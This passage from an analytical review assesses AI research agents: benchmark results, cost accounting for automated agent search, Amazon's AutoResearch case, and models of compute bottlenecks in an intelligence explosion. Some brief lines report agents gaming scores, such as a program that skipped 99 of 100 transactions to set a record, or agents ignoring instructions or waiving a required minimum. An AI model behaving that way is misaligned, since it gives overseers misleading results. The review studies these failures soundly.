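*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), an earlier benchmark, covers more topics with much smaller budgets. It takes the code from five prominent 2025 conference papers and removes each paper's new method, leaving the data, the scoring scripts and the older methods used for comparison. An agent running on GPT-5 then had up to 24 hours on one GPU to find a better method.

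The agent beat the older methods in only 1 of 15 runs. In that run it also beat the method from the original paper, so it could produce a very good result, but not reliably. Its performance stopped improving after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues blame impatience, poor use of time and overconfidence in weak ideas. Kirgis and colleagues later gave a similar explanation for a stronger model.

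GPT-5 is now well behind the best models, so the 1 in 15 figure is probably out of date. But ScientistTwo's 80% success rate isn't a fair measure of the progress since then, because it started with the published methods that ResearchGym withholds.

### Changing the run or changing the method

Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at what agents change when they try to improve a training algorithm in *AI4AI-Bench*. The benchmark has ten research codebases for tasks such as fine-tuning a model to write code and removing weights from a model to make it smaller. An agent has four hours on one GPU to edit the code, and it can check its ideas with a quick approximate score. The final code then runs from the beginning for up to 12 hours, and a separate program measures the result.

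The ten tasks use different measures, so Chi and colleagues convert each result to a common scale. The original code scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. For a task where higher is better, a result $x$ that beats the original result $b$ gets

$$0.1 + 0.9\,\frac{x-b}{x^*-b}$$

where $x^*$ is the best value the measure allows. On the task about writing code, for example, the original algorithm produced a model that solved 12.7% of the test problems. The best submission raised this to 13.8%, which gives a score of 0.111.

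Chi and colleagues tested six models, most of them at several levels of reasoning effort. The average score was 0.166, and the best model, Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 of 290 attempts, the agent scored below 0.1, either because its code did worse than the original or because it produced nothing usable.

These scores look worse than they are. To score 1 on the code-writing task, a model with 1.5 billion parameters would have to solve every problem, and probably no training algorithm could achieve that in 12 hours. The benchmark also has no human scores, so we can't tell whether a good researcher would get 0.2 or 0.5 in the same four hours.

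The agents' edits are more revealing. Chi and colleagues had a language model sort the changes into two groups. Some affect only the training run, such as its length or learning rate. Others affect how the model learns, such as the error it tries to reduce or the rule for updating its weights. Of the 263 submissions with a change that fit the categories, 141 contained only changes to the training run.

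The 122 that changed how the model learns scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Part of this gap comes from one task, in which several agents replaced reinforcement learning with imitation of perfect solutions and reached the maximum score. Without that task, the averages are 0.182 and 0.128. Stronger models were also more likely to change how the model learns, so the gap doesn't show that a weaker model would gain by trying it.

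Raising the reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest level increased the share of these deeper changes from 8% to 64% and the average score from 0.094 to 0.196. The agents' caution therefore seems to depend partly on this setting.

The same distinction matters in the dispute over whether Karpathy's autoresearch is just AutoML under another name. Chi and colleagues cite an experiment in which the agent's edits behaved like a search over settings, and two classical optimizers did better than the agent. This result supports the critics who call it AutoML, at least for that script.

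In a few submissions, the agents worked more like good researchers. One task was to combine 72 versions of an image model into a single better one. Testing a combination took about 190 seconds, so one agent first built a test that took 0.38 seconds, then used it to compare five methods. Creating a fast, trustworthy measurement is often a large part of research, and an agent that can do it depends less on people to supply the score.

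### What agents finish at OpenAI

Agents are getting better at everyday research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents speed up the company's own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

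A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without human intervention. This is stricter than the definition used in September, when Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention.

The success rates depend on which tasks researchers give to agents. People may give agents harder work as they improve, which would make the figures understate the progress. People may also have learned to avoid tasks that agents are bad at, which would make the figures overstate it. Either way, doubling the success rate in seven months is fast, and it happened in real work rather than on a benchmark.

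The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. A lack of clear feedback doesn't easily explain the difference, because this code is one of the easier kinds of work to score. Engineers can test whether it gives correct answers and measure how fast it is. Writing it may be harder than monitoring training runs.

An agent that can finish individual tasks may also fail to finish a whole project. Suppose a project consists of five tasks in a row, each with a 46% chance of success. If nobody notices and repairs a failure, all five succeed only 2% of the time. Even at 79% per task, all five succeed only 31% of the time. A person who checks the work after each step can prevent most of these project failures, and so can an agent that recognizes its own mistakes.

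At OpenAI, people still do much of the work that has no clear score. Fortune quotes the company saying that people "set our research priorities" and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

### Ability, feedback or set-up?

Some of the failures in the shadow evaluations look like faults in the harness. A few lines of code could reject a paper that is too long or restart an agent that stops early. Kirgis and colleagues added a restart rule to the Codex run. They also required at least 48 hours of exploration in the main runs, but let a helper agent waive this minimum, which made it easy to ignore.

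*SciΠvot* (2026), a benchmark of scientific judgment, notes that as the list of written rules grows, models follow instructions less reliably and the extra text uses up tokens. Putting rules in code avoids these problems, but only for things that code can check, and a simple script can't check whether a dataset is convincing.

Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, put more weight on the set-up. They work at Sakana AI, the company behind The AI Scientist. They think fully autonomous research agents consider too narrow a range of ideas (a small "ideation radius") and are prone to short-sighted hill-climbing, in which an agent keeps making whichever small change raises the score next.

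The system tries to overcome these limits by creating a score when a person has supplied only a description of the research. One agent turns the description into an experimental design, and another writes the code that will score the results. A separate program can test the final result on different data. Several agents then work in parallel, and each must write down a hypothesis that an experiment could disprove and a list of checks before it runs anything.

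Having an AI write the score is a sensible way to extend automated search to less clearly defined problems, but the score may leave out what the person cared about, and another AI does the checking. Working alone, the system produced an optimizer that matched or beat a standard one on 5 of 7 new control tasks, though these tasks still have a clear measure. A conference accepted a paper that people wrote with the help of an early version of the system. They submitted only that paper, so it was not a lucky success picked from many attempts. However, it shows what people and agents can do together rather than what agents can do alone.

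Better feedback during a run would probably not have changed the outcome of the shadow evaluations, because the agents already had accurate criticism and used it badly. But if AI reviewers could reliably recognize good research, developers could use their verdicts to train models on open-ended questions. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but point out that both papers in their study were bad. A reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. An inexpensive test would be to give the reviewers a mixture of strong and weak human papers on the same topics.

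An outer loop could also use AI reviewers to grade research, but this would be risky. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine experiments, some AI reviewers were far more lenient than others. A loop that relied on a lenient reviewer would select agents whose work that reviewer scored highly, and the scores would rise whether or not the research got better.

The agents' lack of ability seems to be the largest part of the problem. In InnovationEval, the agents had a clear measure and plenty of computing time, and some of them knew the answer, yet none matched the original method. More reasoning effort also improved results in AI4AI-Bench and the pilot runs of the shadow evaluations, which suggests that better models would do better with the same harness and feedback. In METR's tests, models were likewise weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

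Models are getting better at work that has no simple score, and newer ones already do a fair amount of it. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on Epoch's own tasks, which include planning research projects, and graded them by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65%. An outer loop like the one in AIDE² can't directly improve this ability because it doesn't change the model's weights. It could find a harness that makes an agent explore for longer or use its budget more sensibly, but someone would still have to judge whether the resulting papers were any good.

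## How should a speedup bought with heavy computation be judged?

A speedup that took a lot of computation should be compared with what a simpler method would have achieved with the same resources, counting everything the search used. AIDE² has not yet been judged this way, because Srikanth and colleagues report neither the total resources their run used nor a comparison with a simpler search given the same amount. When other researchers have made such comparisons, simple methods have often done about as well as elaborate ones.

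### Four kinds of speedup

Two years is about 91 times as long as eight days, but that ratio measures only calendar time. An automated system can also save labor, money or computing, and it may do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Suppose one engineer works full-time on an agent for two years at $150 an hour and grades 20 versions of it at $300 each. After someone else spends a month preparing the tasks and scoring code, an automated run grades 100 versions and produces an equally good agent in eight days. The two years and the eight days come from Weco's comparison, and the other numbers are invented.

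| Resource | Engineer | Automated run | Speedup or saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 730 days | 8 days | 91 times |
| Human labor | 4,000 hours | 160 hours | 25 times |
| Money | $606,000 | $54,000 | 11 times |
| Computing | $6,000 | $30,000 | 0.2 times (five times as much) |

Calendar time is the easiest of the four to reduce, because a company can use more machines. If each grade takes 60 one-hour runs, one machine needs 250 days for 100 grades, while 30 machines need just over eight. With 60 machines, the 91-fold speedup would become about 175-fold without any improvement in the method. More than 60 machines wouldn't help, because the outer loop can't write the next agent until the current one has been graded.

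Elapsed time also understates the computing used when several searches run side by side. If Weco ran its three searches at the same time, they would still take eight days but use about three times as much computing as one.

Calendar time can still be the right measure. A company that needs a better agent before its competitors have one may be willing to pay for the extra machines.

### What a fixed budget leaves out

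The fixed dollar budget for each task in AIDE² controls the cost of using an agent. It doesn't cover the cost of finding AIDE₈₅, which includes grading all the rewrites that the loop rejected.

That cost is the number of agents multiplied by the number of tasks, the number of repeats and the budget per run. As a hypothetical example, take 100 agents, 20 tasks, three repeats and $5 a run:

$$100 \times 20 \times 3 \times \$5 = \$30{,}000$$

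The real figure could be much higher or lower, because proposals too buggy to grade would reduce it and the outer-loop agent's own model calls would add to it. Srikanth and colleagues say that further runs of their ignition test would be "prohibitively costly", and that a loop like theirs shifts "part of the bottleneck from expert engineering effort toward compute".

At $150 an hour, $30,000 pays for 200 hours, or five weeks, of one engineer's time. A search at that price would be a bargain if it replaced two years of engineering, but a poor deal if an engineer could have found the same improvements in a month.

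### When does a search pay for itself?

A search has a fixed cost $C$, and every later use of the new agent may save some money. If the old agent costs $c_0$ per use and the new one gets the same result for $c_1$, the search pays for itself after

$$n = \frac{C}{c_0 - c_1}$$

uses. Weco's results on ALE-Bench, the set of programming-contest problems, allow a rough calculation. AIDE₀ scored 1,796 with the expensive model Fable 5 and $20 per run. AIDE₈₅ scored 1,790 with the cheap Gemini 3 Flash and only $5. For someone who would otherwise have used AIDE₀ with Fable 5, the new agent saves $15 a run, so a $30,000 search would pay for itself after 2,000 runs. Counting three searches, it would take 6,000.

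A company that sells an optimizer might reach 2,000 runs quickly, but a small research group might not get there before a new model made the agent obsolete. The savings also depend on which agent would be used otherwise. AIDE₈₅ and AIDE-human tied on MLE-Bench with the same $5 budget, so someone who already had AIDE-human and mainly entered Kaggle competitions would save little or nothing by switching.

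Often the new agent is more accurate but also more expensive to run. Then it makes sense to compare the cost of each correct answer. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the shares of questions that the old and new agents get right. After $n$ questions, the new agent has cost $C + nc_1$ and given $np_1$ correct answers. The two agents' costs per correct answer are equal when

$$\frac{C + nc_1}{np_1} = \frac{c_0}{p_0}, \quad\text{so}\quad n = \frac{C}{c_0\,p_1/p_0 - c_1}$$

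Suppose the old agent gets 60% of questions right at 1 cent per question, the new one gets 75% right at 1.2 cents, and the search that found the new one cost $15. Because the new agent costs less per correct answer, the search pays for itself after 30,000 questions. If the new agent cost 1.25 cents or more per question, the search would never pay for itself.

*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) measured this for a system in which one model designs agents to answer questions. The designed agents usually cost more per question than the human-designed ones they started from. On two of four datasets, the best designed agent broke even after about 15,000 questions. On the other two it never did, even though accuracy on one of them, a set of math problems in several languages, rose from 38% to 52%.

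These experiments used older models, and the calculation assigns every correct answer the same value. In medicine or chip design, a few extra correct answers could be worth far more than the search cost.

### What would the same money have bought?

A search that tries 100 agents will usually find one better than the agent it started with. To show that the search method deserves the credit, researchers need to spend the same amount in other ways:

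- Make many independent attempts and keep the best.
- Run a simple loop that keeps each change that helps.
- Give human experts the same tools and resources.

For AIDE², the first of these would mean asking for 99 separate rewrites of AIDE₀ and grading each one. If the best were as good as AIDE₈₅, building on earlier rewrites would have added nothing. El and colleagues ran a similar test. When the designing model saw all its earlier designs, its best agents averaged 52.2% on new questions. When it started afresh each time, its best agents averaged 55.9%. Showing it only the best earlier designs gave 55.2%, so independent attempts did at least as well as building on earlier designs.

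*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, a system that evolves programs. Each method had $20 to find better bounds for each of nine mathematical problems. Independent attempts matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. A loop that showed the model a random selection of earlier working programs did so on six.

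ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so the exact counts mean little, but its extra machinery gave no clear advantage. How people set up a problem mattered more. On one problem, all the methods improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem, they all reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. Hints in the prompt mattered too. ShinkaEvolve matched its published result for packing circles into a square in all three runs with expert hints, but in only one of three without them. A fair test therefore has to give every method the same hints.

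Gideoni and colleagues also compared searches for agent harnesses on competition mathematics. Every search selected harnesses that did worse on new problems than a simple majority vote among several answers. The searches had scored each candidate only a few times, so they tended to select ones that had scored well by chance.

Simple methods don't always do as well as more complex ones. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compares ways of writing programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. Each method got ten runs of 64 proposals. Repeated prompting gained little after the first few proposals, while the evolving programs kept improving. Feedback from earlier attempts is probably most useful when good solutions take many steps to build.

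The size of the budget can also change which method wins. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary methods 40 times each, with 200 steps per run. On a task about cheap data transfers between computers, EvoX ranked last in a typical single run but first when the researchers compared each method's best result from all 40 runs. The best way to divide a budget also depended on the method. On another task, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with four long runs, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 short ones.

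The ranking at 40 runs depends on each method's luckiest run, so another 40 runs could produce a different winner. Still, a comparison at one budget can easily mislead. More runs also turned up more cheating. One method's record score came from a program that scheduled one of 100 transactions and skipped the rest.

### A controlled comparison of research agents

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) introduced the benchmark of 18 machine-learning research tasks that Weco later used as one of its held-out tests. Weco's chief executive is a co-author of the paper. Research agents usually come with their own tools for editing and running code, so a good result may be due to the tools rather than the search method. Zou and colleagues gave six agents the same model, code editor and limit of 100 experiments, and ran each three times on every task.

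| Agent | Search method | Average improvement | Tokens per run (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages, with a journal | 0.193 | 1.43 |
| Autoresearch | Keeps each change that helps | 0.192 | 1.74 |
| AIDE | Tree search that builds on the best program | 0.178 | 1.74 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolves a population of programs | 0.151 | 0.93 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Tests a list of ideas separately | 0.132 | 2.29 |
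| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 | 1.08 |

Karpathy's simple loop tied with the most complicated method. It did especially well on tasks where many small changes help, but tended to get stuck where most changes fail. Zou and colleagues then built AdaptiveSearch, an agent that starts with the simple loop and explores several branches once progress stops. It scored 0.208, but its lead is small compared with the differences between repeated runs, and they designed it after seeing how the other agents did on the same tasks.

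Weco tested its own agents under the same limits, so their scores are roughly comparable. AIDE₀ scored 0.150 and AIDE₈₅ scored 0.199, with a standard error of 0.011. On this benchmark, eight days of automated rewriting brought a weak agent to about the level of a simple loop anyone can download. The benchmark doesn't reward AIDE₈₅ for its shorter prompts, and AIDE₈₅ may have a clearer advantage elsewhere. Running Karpathy's loop on ALE-Bench with $5 per run would be a cheap way to check.

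Zou and colleagues found no correlation between the number of tokens a run used and how much it improved the code. More computation may still help. All the runs had the same number of experiments, and the analysis pooled tasks with very different scope for improvement, which could hide a modest benefit from using more tokens. But the results do show that an agent can use many more tokens than other agents and still do worse.

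### From one task to a whole field

Making one task much faster may only slightly speed up the project it belongs to. Amdahl's law, which Lambert applied to adding more workers, gives the overall effect if the task's speedup replaces the number of workers in the formula.

If a research team spends 30% of its time tuning code and an agent makes the tuning ten times as fast, the team's work as a whole becomes 1/(0.7 + 0.3/10), or about 1.37, times as fast. Even if tuning took no time at all, the factor would be only 1.43.

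The formula assumes that the team keeps doing the same mix of work, but people do more of whatever becomes cheap. If an agent can test an idea overnight for $5, a team may test hundreds of ideas it would previously have skipped. Some of those tests may replace slower work, such as arguing over which idea to try. To allow for this, economists ask how easily one input to research can replace another.

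### Will research run out of computing power?

AI research needs both labor and computing for experiments. If AI systems supplied unlimited labor but the number of chips stayed the same, progress might accelerate for a long time or soon get stuck. Economists often represent this with a *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) function:

$$Y = \big(aK^{\rho} + (1-a)L^{\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}$$

$Y$ is the rate of useful research, $K$ is computing power for experiments, and $L$ is labor, all relative to today's levels. The weight $a$ sets how much computing power matters at the start. The exponent $\rho$ describes how easily one input can replace the other. When $\rho$ is negative, a shortage of either input holds back research.

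With equal weights and an exponent of −1, and with computing fixed at 1, the function simplifies to

$$Y = \frac{2}{1 + 1/L}$$

Ten times as much labor makes research 1.8 times as fast, a hundred times as much makes it 1.98 times as fast, and no amount of labor can make it more than twice as fast.

That limit is very sensitive to the exponent. There is no limit if the exponent is zero or above, while at −0.2, equal weights give a limit of 32. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also uses −0.2 and gets a limit of about 30. A 30-fold acceleration would be dramatic even if it eventually stopped.

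The limit also depends on the starting weight of computing. AI companies have increased their computing much faster than their staff, so labor may already be the scarcer input. If computing had a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the limit at an exponent of −1 would be 10 instead of 2.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how easily labor and computing replace each other. This measure, the *elasticity of substitution*, equals $1/(1-\rho)$. If it is above 1, extra labor can make up for a lack of computing, but if it is below 1, a shortage of computing eventually limits progress.

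Whitfill and Wu's first estimate was 2.58. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, companies used much more of it per employee, which suggests that computing and labor can replace each other. But the largest models have grown so fast that an experiment close to their scale has become more expensive relative to wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing, the estimate fell to about zero, which means that extra labor is useless without more experiments.

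Neither figure is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 data points and had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. This assumption implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the second estimate could be badly wrong.

The disagreement is partly about whether small experiments can replace large ones. Better researchers, human or AI, can design experiments that need less computation and choose more carefully which ones to run. But some improvements may only help in a large model, which Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes as a crux of the debate. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of changes that help more at larger scales, and much of the rest from better data. Gains on small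 models may also fail to carry over to larger ones. One of the best methods that Anthropic's agents found on small models gave no clear improvement on Claude Sonnet 4.0.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes the strongest recent case that acceleration is possible with a fixed number of chips. In his model, AI has to improve quickly in both capability (the kinds of research task it can do) and efficiency (how much research it does with each unit of computing). If only efficiency improved, people would slow research down because they would still have to do the tasks that AI can't, and if only capability improved, the same computing would have to cover more and more tasks.

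For each of these, Tadepalli estimates a rate of return. For efficiency, it is the number of times the supply of AI labor doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1:

- Capability: 3.45, with a 95% range from 0.60 to 8.22.
- Efficiency: 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52.

The model produced a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. Most of the uncertainty comes from efficiency. None of the simulations accelerated in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. A better harness is an efficiency gain in this sense, so an outer loop that kept finding improvements could ease the tighter of the two constraints.

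However, Tadepalli's model covers the computing that runs AI researchers but not the computing for their experiments. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* includes the latter and gives it about two-thirds of the influence on research progress, so doubling labor raises research output by only about 26%. This cuts the returns to roughly a third of their previous value, below 1. If the same cut applied to Tadepalli's efficiency estimate, even the top of his range would fall to 0.84. The two calculations use different data, so this is only a rough guide, but including experiments could change the answer.

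AIDE² has the same problem on a small scale. Grading takes up most of the cost, so an outer-loop agent that produced rewrites for free would hardly reduce the total. An agent that needed only 20 rewrites to find what now takes 99 would cut the total by about 80%. Better judgment can therefore replace some computing, but nobody knows how much it could replace at a leading AI company. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much they achieve. This would be expensive, but it would provide much better evidence than a few years of company accounts.

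### Twelve weeks at Amazon

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's book-recommendation team used a version of Karpathy's loop on two real systems. The project lasted twelve weeks and included more than 220 experiments.

In the system that used more computation, agents rewrote the code that decides which books are similar. Each experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs. The score was how often a customer's next purchase was among the six most similar books. Engineers had spent four weeks of labor on a version that scored 3.79%. After about ten weeks and 60 experiments, the agents reached 6.90%, 1.82 times the engineers' score.

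The 6.90% score comes from the best of 11 test dates. The average was 6.18%, still 1.63 times the engineers' score. The gain looks real, but it isn't a speedup in calendar time, because the agents had much more time than the engineers. Nobody tested what the engineers would have achieved with another ten weeks.

People also had to redesign the system along the way:

| Set-up | Best score |
|---|---|
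| Engineers' version | 3.79% |
| Agent that can change only settings and model design | 3.73% |
| Agent that can rewrite all the training code | 4.17% |
| With a second agent that fixes bugs before each run | 5.48% |
| With a third agent that suggests a new direction when progress stops | 6.90% |

Chandran and colleagues credit the added agents for the later gains, but each set-up built on the experiments before it, so more time may explain part of the improvement. The second agent was useful. It found 14 bugs the first time it ran, including one that would have left seven of eight GPUs idle for more than ten hours.

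Both systems wasted a good deal of computing. In the expensive one, 18% of experiments failed for technical reasons, and in the cheaper one, about a third were unproductive. At least six times, the agent retried a training length that had already failed, despite instructions not to.

Chandran and colleagues estimate that the loop saved about eight engineer-weeks. The estimate includes the labor equivalent of the wasted experiments, which should count against the savings. It also includes the manual work that 220 experiments would have required, but an engineer might have reached the same result with far fewer. They don't report subtracting the time people spent building the system, revising its instructions and checking its results.

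The most valuable result may be a 5.8-fold increase in catalog coverage, which no speedup figure includes. The engineers' version covered only about 17% of the catalog because it ignored books without enough purchase data. An agent noticed this while working on something else and added a way to place the remaining books using their text.

All these results come from past data, and tests with customers were still underway. *AutoLR* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports live results from a similar system at NetEase, a Chinese games company. After 1,586 evaluations, nine changes to the company's recommendations had gone into production with measured gains among users, or about one change per 176 evaluations.

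The language model calls cost 3 to 4 yuan per round, or about 50 cents. At that rate, all the evaluations together would cost less than $1,000. But the per-round figure excludes the computing needed to train the recommendation models, which could easily cost far more. It also applies only to rounds run after NetEase switched to cheaper language models.

### Measuring automation inside companies

Companies that do AI research hold most of the data needed to judge whether AI is speeding it up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. Several correspond to the different kinds of speedup. The number of researchers and how they spend their time measure labor, and the share of spending that goes to capital rather than staff measures money. Another measure tracks how a company divides its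 computing between uses.

Each of these measures can mislead on its own. Capital's share of spending would rise if AI replaced researchers, but also if chips became more expensive. If the number of researchers fell at the same time, automation would be a more likely explanation. Chan and colleagues also want companies to run randomized trials that compare people working with and without AI, and to check whether safety research is speeding up as much as other research. Since some of this information is commercially sensitive, they suggest companies report it to governments in confidence.

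To apply Amdahl's law, we need to know how much time each part of the job used to take and how much faster it has become. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after the US government's database of jobs and their tasks, offers a starting point. It divides AI research into six categories and more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for problems. Each task has a rating from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it with little or no human involvement.

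The list makes it harder to mistake progress on a few easily measured tasks for progress on the whole job. AIDE² and similar systems cover only a few of the sixty tasks. But the ratings are Epoch AI's subjective judgments, and they don't include how long each task takes. Combining them with the records of researchers' time that Chan and colleagues propose would give a much better estimate of the overall speedup. Even that estimate could miss progress if AI systems do research in a way that doesn't resemble the human process.

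### Questions to ask about a claimed speedup

- Did the system save calendar time, labor, money or computing, and how much more of the others did it use?
- What did the whole search cost, including failed candidates, repeated runs and human preparation?
- How many uses would recover that cost, and will the result still be useful by then?
- How well would independent attempts or a simple loop have done for the same total cost?
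- What could experts have achieved with the same time, money and tools?
- Does the result hold at several budgets, or only at the one reported?
- How much of the whole job became faster, and what limits the rest?
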